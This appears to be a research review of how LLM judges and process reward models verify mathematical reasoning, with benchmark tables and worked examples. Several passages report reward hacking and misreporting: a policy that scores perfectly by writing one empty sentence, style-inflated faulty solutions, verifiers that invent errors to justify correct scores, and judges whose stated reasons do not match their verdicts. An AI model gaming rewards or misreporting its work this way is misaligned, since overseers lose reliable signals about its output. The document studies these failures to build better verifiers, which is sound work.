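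Locating the first error was harder than labelling steps. GPT-5 scored 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5, while Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5. When the judges instead labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one marked incorrect, Gemini's score rose to 62.8 and GPT-5's to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The solutions and their errors were the same in both versions, so these verdicts depended on something other than the logic of the proof.

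Longer reasoning raised the open model gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, which suggests that quick judgements repeatedly miss the same errors.

Pandit and colleagues found that models verify their own steps better than they write them. However, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, and as a judge it labelled most steps correct whoever had written them. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at catching errors, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some ability to solve problems before it can verify solutions.

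### Partial credit when an early step fails

Competition markers also have to decide how many points to deduct for an error. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that matched specific deductions in the marking scheme. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7. An error in a fundamental step typically lost points under several criteria, because later parts of the proof relied on that step.

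Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between graders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. By this measure, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 models compared reached an agreement of 0.70 with the annotators' grades, even when the prompt included a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the highest agreement was 0.53.

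In a closer comparison of four models, three gave too many points on average: Gemini 3 Pro by 1.35, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. One possible reason for the generous scores is that the models award each point separately and ignore how the points depend on each other. A marker who gave the faulty school chain one point for each calculation without a mistake of its own would award four out of five, although three of those four calculations rely on a wrong number. The averages can't confirm this, because a model that missed the errors would also give too many points.

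A different grading method can reduce this generosity. Ospanov and colleagues built a grader in which the model first writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the defences are, rating those for promising grades more often. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's average excess fell to 0.34 points and its agreement with the annotators rose from about 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution, so it would not help with a new theorem.

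### Do stronger models fail less?

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, provides the cleanest comparison across model generations. It avoids disputes about labels by using proofs in a very small logical language. The prompt explains every rule of the language, and a program determines whether each proof is correct. The main set has 300 proofs with a median length of 29 lines, half of them flawed. The judge must give a verdict and, for a flawed proof, identify the first error and its type. A harder set has 50 deeply nested proofs of 720 to 987 lines, 41 of them sound and 9 with a single planted error.

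| Judge | Short proofs: right verdict | Short proofs: right verdict and error | Long proofs: right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | not tested |
| o4-mini | 87% | 79% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 86% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | not reported | 48% |

The stronger models do clearly better on the short proofs, and the gap between noticing an error and identifying it narrows to 17 points for GPT-4.1 and 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weaker models were all too lenient on Hard2Verify, but here they erred in both directions. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the 300 proofs, while DeepSeek-V3 rejected 97%.

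A model that followed a chain's logic would judge the same inference the same way wherever it appeared, but even highly accurate models can fail to do this. In three proofs, GPT-5 objected to a step that applied one of De Morgan's laws and removed a double negation at the same time, which the language does not allow. In a fourth proof, it accepted a step with exactly the same form. GPT-5.2 was similarly inconsistent about a rule that needs a statement and its negation. It accepted the pair in some proofs but wrongly insisted on a particular order in others.

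Arkoudas and Batzoglou found these cases by reading the outputs, so the cases don't show how common the problem is, and some may be due to random variation. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their own tests five times each, about 92% of the runs matched the most common result for that test. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report a more systematic version of the problem, in which models often write proofs containing locally incorrect inferences that they reject when they see them in isolation.

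The strongest models struggle with the long proofs. All four models did worse than a judge that passed every proof, which would be right 82% of the time. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 26 of the 50 proofs, and since only 9 are flawed, it must have rejected at least 17 sound ones. Length alone could produce this result. If a judge wrongly objected to one line in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 55% of sound 800-line proofs. With only 50 proofs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the order of the four models is uncertain.

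GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.2 at completing proofs but worse at checking them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests advanced mathematics up to doctoral level, likewise found that models that are better at proving are not necessarily better at verifying, and that frontier models still miss critical errors. Naik and colleagues found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. The prompt affected the accuracy of every model they tested. Improving the prompt may therefore help a verifier more than switching to a stronger model.

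Of the tests on the school chain, these judges have the most trouble with the one that deletes a step, although the evidence comes mainly from 2025 models and imperfect labels. In 2025, judges also often failed to name the first error, but the best models now do this reliably in short formal proofs. There is less evidence on rewording, and GPT-5's treatment of De Morgan's laws suggests that strong models can still fail that test. None of these studies swapped independent steps. The models in the long-proof test date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may well do better, but a high score on short proofs would not be enough to show that they do.

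## Do trained step scorers respond to logic or to style?

The judges in the previous section were general-purpose models following a prompt, whereas developers train a process reward model (PRM) specifically to score steps. They usually take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a number, and train it on solutions in which each step has a label. The number's meaning depends on where the labels come from.

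### Labels from people and labels from outcomes

A PRM trained on human labels, such as those in PRM800K, estimates the probability that a step is correct. Human labels are expensive, so many developers instead use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model samples several continuations of the solution from a given step and a program counts how many reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations per step for solutions to about 500,000 problems. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a "hard" label marks the step correct if at least one does.

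A PRM trained on these labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is a forecast rather than a judgement of the step, and the two can differ. In the faulty school chain, a continuation that drops the remainder still reaches 3, so step 1 gets the hard label "correct". On a very difficult problem, a sound step may be labelled "wrong" because the model can't finish the solution. *ReARTeR* (2025) also reports that this labelling method often gives most questions disproportionately high scores.

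Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels by training versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The average ProcessBench score was 40.1 with 860,000 solutions labelled from continuations, 46.5 when a larger language model labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 with only 264,000 human-labelled samples. When the PRMs were instead used to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, and the chosen solutions had the correct final answer 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9% of the time. A simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are small, but they show that a PRM can look slightly better at choosing answers while being much worse at finding errors.

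The paper also gives results for flawed chains that end in the right answer, so readers can check whether the answer influences the verdict. The table shows how often two PRMs built on the same 7B model located the first error. One was trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier dataset labelled from continuations, and the other on PRM800K.

| Source of problems | Continuation labels: all flawed chains | Continuation labels: right answer | Human labels: all flawed chains | Human labels: right answer |
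|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 18.9% | 9.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 4.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 28.2% |

The first PRM found errors far less often when the answer was right, while the second did about equally well either way. We would expect this from their labels, since a flawed step that still leads to the right answer counts as a success in the first PRM's training data and as a mistake in the second's. The two PRMs were also trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

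Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the larger language model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data in their first trial. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, in 7B and 72B versions, on data filtered this way. The 72B version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, and on the three harder sets it located errors about as often in flawed chains that reached the right answer as in flawed chains overall.

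### Combining the step scores

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of the faulty school chain 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The minimum is 0.2, the product is about 0.05, the mean is 0.62 and the last score is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the chain fails if the developer uses the minimum or the product, and passes if the developer uses the mean or the last score.

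If each score is the probability that a step is correct, taking the minimum or the product makes sense, because one bad step is enough to make a chain wrong. If the scores are instead forecasts of success, the last one already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying them would count the same information more than once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, and the minimum or product worked best for the others.

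But taking the minimum step score doesn't guarantee that the result depends on the intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues found that for four of the open PRMs they examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Because that step usually contains the answer, they conclude that these PRMs had shifted toward judging outcomes. Final steps can contain errors too, but it would be surprising if they were the weakest step so often.

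### Changing the question

A faithful verifier should reject a solution that answers a different question. Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this with small Skywork and Llama reward models in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). They removed the question, changed its numbers, replaced it with a question from another problem, or deleted part of the solution. Removing the question affected the scores least, and changing its numbers generally affected them more than replacing it with another question.

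When a 7B Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 64.4% without a PRM. It was 67.2% when the PRM's input omitted the question and 64.7% when the input contained the wrong question. When a Llama PRM chose among eight solutions from a much weaker model, average accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 24.8% without a PRM. It was 31.1% with the question omitted and 23.2% with the wrong question, which was lower than without a PRM.

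The evidence does not fully support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models check whether a text is coherent rather than whether the reasoning is right. A solution often repeats the facts it needs, so a verifier can do much of its checking without the question. For example, a reader who sees only the school chain can still check that 96 − 15 is 81. A verifier should also change its score when the question contradicts the solution, as these models did. The researchers deleted steps rather than replacing them with false ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models notice an invalid inference.

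Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, added edits of that kind. They had GPT-4o reword chains from ProcessBench, make them longer or shorter, or insert an unfounded assumption. They also changed or removed the question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7B PRMs, using the minimum step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the last score for Skywork.

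| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the text longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the text shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Use an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording and changes of length moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The results for unrelated questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues report in the main text that Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's stayed almost the same, but the averages in the appendix show a larger fall for Qwen. Skywork's average change was −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The claim that only Skywork's scores respond to a mismatched question is therefore doubtful.

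Both PRMs responded inconsistently to invented assumptions. Qwen's score often fell by the full 1.0, but for many other chains it hardly moved. Some of these chains may have already scored near zero, leaving little room to fall. In others, the assumption may be harmless. In the paper's example, a solution about remainders adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". Nothing supports this, but if no later step uses it, the conclusion is as sound as before.

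### Are they "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. Their finding that scores changed little when GPT-4o reworded the chains is compatible with this conclusion, because the rewordings were presumably as fluent as the originals, and a fluency detector would score both versions the same. But a PRM that judged only logic would also do so. To tell whether PRMs respond to fluency or logic, one would have to compare a sound but clumsy chain with a polished but faulty one.

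The other edits are evidence against the phrase, at least for Qwen. Changing the numbers in the question does not affect the solution's fluency, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. Inserting an assumption barely affects fluency, and the score fell by 0.78. Qwen must be responding to content in these cases, though not reliably. The phrase fits Skywork better, since its score changed only slightly when assumptions were inserted.

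### Reordering and padding the steps

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) ran the swapping test that the studies of prompted judges lacked. The researchers had a Llama model write solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems and planted an error in half of them. Filtering left 4,687 chains. They then made three kinds of edit that should not affect whether a chain is correct: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that do not depend on each other, and adding phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

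The table gives the correlation between each PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answers, and how much each edit reduced that correlation. A negative reduction means the correlation rose.

| Verifier | Correlation before edits | Loss from restatements | Loss from reordering | Loss from confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
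| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3 8B with a prompt | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Confident phrases had little effect, which agrees with Tiwari and colleagues' results on rewording. Reordering and padding had much larger effects. The RLHFlow PRM looks robust only because its scores were only weakly related to correctness even before these changes. The prompted Llama model was much more stable than the trained PRMs, although its initial correlation was lower than that of four of them.

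Math-Shepherd and Skywork were the most sensitive to reordering. Both estimate the chance of eventual success, which may make their scores depend on how far the solution seems to have progressed. Some of the score changes may also be justified. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited chains and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, mostly because a step now came before something it needed. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid chains they found, but others may remain among the chains that weren't checked.

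Restatements raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth of its original value in 47.6% of chains. This may be due as much to how the step scores are combined as to the PRM. Shihab and colleagues assume that a chain's score is the mean of its step scores, which anyone can raise by adding high-scoring steps. If the school chain gained two restatements that each scored 0.95 and its other steps kept their scores, its mean would rise from 0.62 to 0.71, but its minimum would stay at 0.2.

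### Why PRMs accept too many bad steps

On PRMBench, a test made mainly of planted errors, the 7B Qwen PRM passed 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces this leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single mistake makes a solution wrong even if many of its steps are correct.

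This imbalance matters because step scorers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −log *r* when a correct step scores *r* and −log(1 − *r*) when an incorrect step does. Suppose the model cannot distinguish some plausible mistakes from the correct steps that resemble them, and 73% of the steps in this mixed group are correct. The average penalty is then lowest if every step in the group scores 0.73, so all the mistakes in the group pass a threshold of 0.5.

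Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect. The penalty is

−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the correct and incorrect step, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Giving both steps 0.73 no longer helps, because only the difference counts. To get more pairs, the researchers also use later steps from the same solution as incorrect continuations, and they introduce pairs in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest.

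With this training, the Qwen PRM's false acceptances on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while its false rejections rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. On ProcessBench, the gain in finding errors was mostly offset by more rejections of sound chains. On OlympiadBench problems, the final version located 58.5% of first errors, up from 54.6%, but passed only 72.6% of the sound chains, down from 85.5%. The combined score there fell from 66.7 to 64.8 and was roughly flat on the other sets.

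The imbalance is probably only part of the explanation. The Qwen PRM learned from Zhang and colleagues' filtered data rather than PRM800K, so the 73.1% figure does not describe its training data, although labels from continuations may be similarly imbalanced. Agrawal and colleagues also tried the ordinary objective on the matched pairs, which contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. False acceptances fell only to 67.3%, compared with 61.8% for the pairwise objective on the same data. Balancing the data had little effect by itself, at least for a model that had already learned to accept too many steps.

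Using later steps as incorrect examples could also make the PRM sensitive to the order of independent steps, which is the weakness that Shihab and colleagues found. In the school chain, step 2 depends only on the question, so 5 × 6 = 30 would be a good first step, but PRISM could use it as an example of a bad one. A final answer that appears before its derivation, by contrast, leaves a gap that a verifier should detect.

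Reducing false acceptances is still worth some false rejections when a PRM picks one answer from many. Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect ones that the PRM accepts. If the PRM never rejects a correct solution and picks at random among those it accepts, its accuracy approaches *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)α) as the number of candidates grows. With *p* = 0.3, this limit is 38% for α = 0.7 and 48% for α = 0.47. If the PRM's only errors are false rejections, more candidates can make up for them.

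### When the PRM supplies the only reward

Errors that rarely matter in ordinary solutions can become common once a model learns to produce them. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, with a PRM's score as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model this small had little chance of doing well on AIME under any reward, so the low accuracy is less revealing than the rise in scores without a similar rise in accuracy.

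The two PRMs failed differently. The model trained with the 7B Qwen PRM learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It received a perfect score within the first 100 training steps but solved nothing. In a sense the score was correct, because the sentence contains no mistake, but the PRM didn't penalize the lack of any inferences. Requiring a final answer would block this trick, though a model might find another.

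The model trained with a 1.5B Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To measure how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rewording lowered the trained model's score to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but the reasoning may not have improved, since faulty content can also earn a high score.

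This is the strongest evidence for the "fluency detector" description, and it also shows the limits of testing ordinary chains. Rewording ordinary chains had almost no effect on the larger Skywork PRM, but the smaller one responded to style once training had found wording that raised its scores. The paper also reports that adversarial optimisation could greatly inflate the small Skywork PRM's scores for flawed solutions, but had little success against the two 7B PRMs.

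PRISM helped when Agrawal and colleagues used it as a reward for another 1.5B model. That model's accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% when the reward came from the original Qwen PRM. The gains did not extend to the hardest problems. Accuracy on OlympiadBench was 4.0% with PRISM and 5.0% with the Qwen PRM, and neither model solved any AIME problems.

### Outside mathematics and in larger models

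A PRM that follows the logic of a chain should also do so in other subjects, at least where no special knowledge is needed. *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,595 chains from 15 language models on scientific and logical problems, and had annotators mark the first error. It tested 13 PRMs and 11 prompted language models, using the same kind of score as ProcessBench.

The 72B Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 across the nine new subjects. The 7B version fell from 73.5 to 26.5. VersaPRM, an 8B model trained on several subjects, scored lower than the 7B Qwen model in mathematics (51.5) but higher on the new subjects (34.1). Training on a wider range of subjects seems to help, which suggests that the mathematical PRMs had partly learned what good mathematics looks like.

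The new problems may simply be harder to judge, because prompted models did worse on them too. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 83.4 to 63.8, and GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning off, fell from 72.7 to 50.1. But the best PRM lost about twice as many points as either. On a set of deductive problems that require no outside knowledge, that PRM found the first error in only 23.2% of flawed chains.

PRMs and prompted models also tended to make different mistakes. The four best PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of flawed chains on average and wrongly flagged an earlier step in 22.7%. For the four best prompted models, the averages were 26.6% and 28.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of verifier but did not test this.

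The 72B PRM also missed 56.7% of first errors in these subjects, so false acceptance is not confined to small PRMs. There is less evidence on whether large PRMs share the other weaknesses. Xu, Tiwari, Shihab and their colleagues ran their edits only on open models of 8B or less, and the models that learned to exploit a PRM had 1.5B parameters. The 72B PRM might react less to reordering and padding, but ProcessBench does not test this because it does not alter sound chains.

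Most of these PRMs are discriminative, meaning they output a score directly. A generative PRM writes a critique before scoring the step, as Zheng and colleagues describe in their survey. Agrawal and colleagues report that ThinkPRM, a 7B generative model, caught 50.9% of the incorrect steps on PRMBench and passed 83.3% of the correct ones, so it was also too lenient, but less so than the Qwen PRM. GenPRM, another 7B generative model, was too strict. It caught 73.9% of the incorrect steps but passed only 52.3% of the correct ones.

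## Do a verifier's written objections explain its verdict?

Generative PRMs and prompted judges can write a critique along with their verdict, so a reader can check each objection against the chain. But a critique can still mislead by reporting an error that isn't there or by giving reasons that didn't affect the verdict.

Suppose a verifier rejects the faulty school chain, in which 12 × 8 = 98. If it objects that 5 × 6 is not 30, a reader can check this and dismiss it. An objection that 12 × 8 is not 98 would be accurate, but the verifier may have rejected the chain only because 3.05 is not a whole number. A reader would then wrongly expect it to catch the same slip in a chain that drops the remainder and ends in 3. Readers can spot an invented error by checking the chain, but finding out whether an accurate objection affected the verdict takes experiments on the verifier.

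### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

Developers often train these verifiers by rewarding right verdicts. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show why this puts no direct constraint on the critique. Given an input *x*, a verifier produces a critique *r* and a verdict *v* with probability π(*r*, *v* | *x*). If the reward is 1 for the correct verdict *v*\* and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

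Σᵣ π(*r*, *v*\* | *x*) = π(*v*\* | *x*).

The sum runs over all possible critiques, so only the total probability of the right verdict matters. A verifier that is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average, even if its objections are invented or its verdicts don't follow from them.

Such a reward could still improve critiques indirectly, since a language model usually writes the critique first and a sound critique makes a correct verdict more likely. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that pick the better of two responses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then decided whether the judge's explanation matched it. On one dataset, 40.0% of the correct verdicts from a 14B Qwen model came with explanations that didn't match. Training on verdicts alone raised the model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of mismatched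 explanations to 46.9%. When the reward also required a matching explanation, accuracy was 76.3% and the share fell to 29.2%. For an 8B model, training on verdicts alone hardly changed the share (45.8% before and 44.6% after), so this training doesn't always make critiques worse, but it didn't fix them in either model.

Gemini 3 Pro was both a judge and the source of the reference explanations, which probably affects these numbers. It had the lowest share of mismatched reasons of any judge tested, at 5.6%. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compared judges' reasons with reasons that people had given. In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the right response, but o3 noticed that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini praised emojis and the heading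 "Under 100 Characters". Wang and colleagues also found that judges trained on verdicts alone gave fewer of the human reasons as training went on. Both papers study preferences, where a judge can have a good reason that the reference lacks, whereas errors in a proof are usually more definite.

### Rewarding accurate critiques: DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied the idea to proofs. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. They had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0.

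The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, the reward is

*R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *R*_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues noticed that a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the issues.

They therefore added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. A critique gets 0 if all its objections are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all are correct, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the objections. This rating, *R*_meta, multiplies the verifier's reward.

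The table applies the rule to the faulty school chain, assuming the experts gave it 0.5 and the output has the required form.

| Critique | Verifier's score | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps 1 and 2 are wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

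Without meta-verification, the first three critiques would all earn 1. The last row follows from an explicit instruction to the meta-verifier to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score penalises a missed error. A verifier that suspects a minor error but cannot find it therefore earns more by passing the proof than by guessing wrongly where the error is. If the experts' score were 0, passing the proof would earn nothing.

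Meta-verification raised the average rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate. This suggests that the original verifier gave some correct scores for bad reasons. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes critiques that report no errors, which get a high rating almost automatically, so invented errors may have been more common among critiques of flawed proofs than an average of 0.85 suggests.

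Shao and colleagues call their verifier "faithful", meaning that the issues it reports exist and justify its score. A critique could meet this standard even if the verifier had based its score on something else, such as the final answer.

The verifier then trains a proof generator, which writes a proof followed by a critique of its own work. Its reward is

*R*_format × (0.76 *R*_Y + 0.24 *R*_Z),

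where *R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_Z is high if the generator predicts that score correctly and its self-critique passes meta-verification. A generator that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof correct. Before this training, the generator tended to approve its own proofs even when the verifier easily found flaws.

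As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training data. For each new proof, the system collects many critiques and has the meta-verifier vote on those that report issues. If the vote upholds enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no objections, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

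For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each and used the critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own verdicts. The results show that the critiques helped the system find and repair mistakes, but they don't separate the effect of meta-verification from that of the large amount of computation.

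### How often is a right verdict badly explained?

*C2-Faith* tests whether a judge can locate an error. *AdvancedMathBench* also compares the judge's reasons with those of experts, using 888 model-written proofs at university level. The experts marked the first fatal error in each flawed proof and any repairable errors before it, and explained what was wrong. In one proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area, step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. The fatal error is in step 9, which treats the only candidate for a minimum as the minimum without proving that a minimum exists.

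The open model gpt-oss-120b acts as meta-verifier and compares each critique with the experts' notes. A reported error matches only if it identifies the same step, gives materially the same reason and is supported by the proof's text. For a flawed proof, a critique that finds all the relevant errors gets full credit. One that finds the fatal error but misses a repairable one, or adds a minor false objection, gets 0.75. A critique that rejects the proof for mostly wrong reasons gets 0.5, as would one that objected only to the signs in step 5. A critique that accepts the proof gets 0.

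Across 11 verifiers, the average score on flawed proofs fell from 57.5 to 45.2 once the reasons counted. This fall of 12.3 points can be used to calculate an upper limit on the share of verdicts with wrong reasons, because each such verdict still gets half credit and so loses only half a point. The last column of the table gives this limit, which would be the true share only if every other critique had received full credit.

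| Verifier | Flawed proofs rejected | Score when reasons count | Right rejections with poor reasons, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 | 15% |

The true share for these five verifiers could also be close to zero if most of the lost credit came from minor omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the flawed proofs, but it usually had a good reason when it rejected one.

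GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as errors. Such objections point to real features of the proof, so a meta-verifier has to judge how much those features matter as well as whether they are there.

The researchers also trained a 35B verifier with each kind of reward and tested it on 94 other proofs. A reward for the verdict alone raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%. A reward that also depended on matching the experts' reasons raised it to 72.1%, and the verifier accepted about the same share of sound proofs. Rewarding good reasons may therefore improve the verdicts too, but the difference is only a few proofs on a test this small.

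### Do the reasons produce the verdict?

None of these methods can detect an accurate critique that had no influence on the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues studied the connection between explanations and verdicts by changing the labels on pairs of summaries and recording how five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the pairs and explained their choices. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one found no clear winner in 94 of them, the other in 92.

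The labels changed many verdicts. Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons without labels and in all 1,000 with them. It still chose the first summary 800 times after the researchers swapped the labels, so it was not simply favouring one kind of source.

Even when the verdict stayed the same, the wording moved towards the label in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in no more than about 10% for the other three models. The paper also reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances are hard to believe because, by the paper's formula, 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two texts about the same summaries.

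Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by having the judge write notes with quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then rank them. When the researchers showed swapped labels and then corrected them, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that wrote their evidence first. The judges that wrote evidence first also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. That was reasonable for near-identical summaries, but a judge that always answered "tie" would look just as stable. The study covers only summarisation and gives no confidence intervals, so it is weak evidence about verifiers of reasoning.

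Changing the evidence instead of the labels tests whether an explanation depends on the text. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun and colleagues changed an important point in one of two responses. An 8B Llama judge updated its explanation in 64.5% of cases, and in 88.9% after training that rewarded well-supported explanations. Sun and colleagues accept that this does not establish how the judge reaches its verdict, which can depend on something else even when the explanation follows the text.

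A more direct test would keep the reported error and change something that should not matter. If a verifier rejects the faulty school chain because of step 1, it should still reject the chain when the last step drops the remainder and ends in 3. If it accepts the chain with 12 × 8 = 98 still in it, its objection to step 1 probably did not decide the first verdict.

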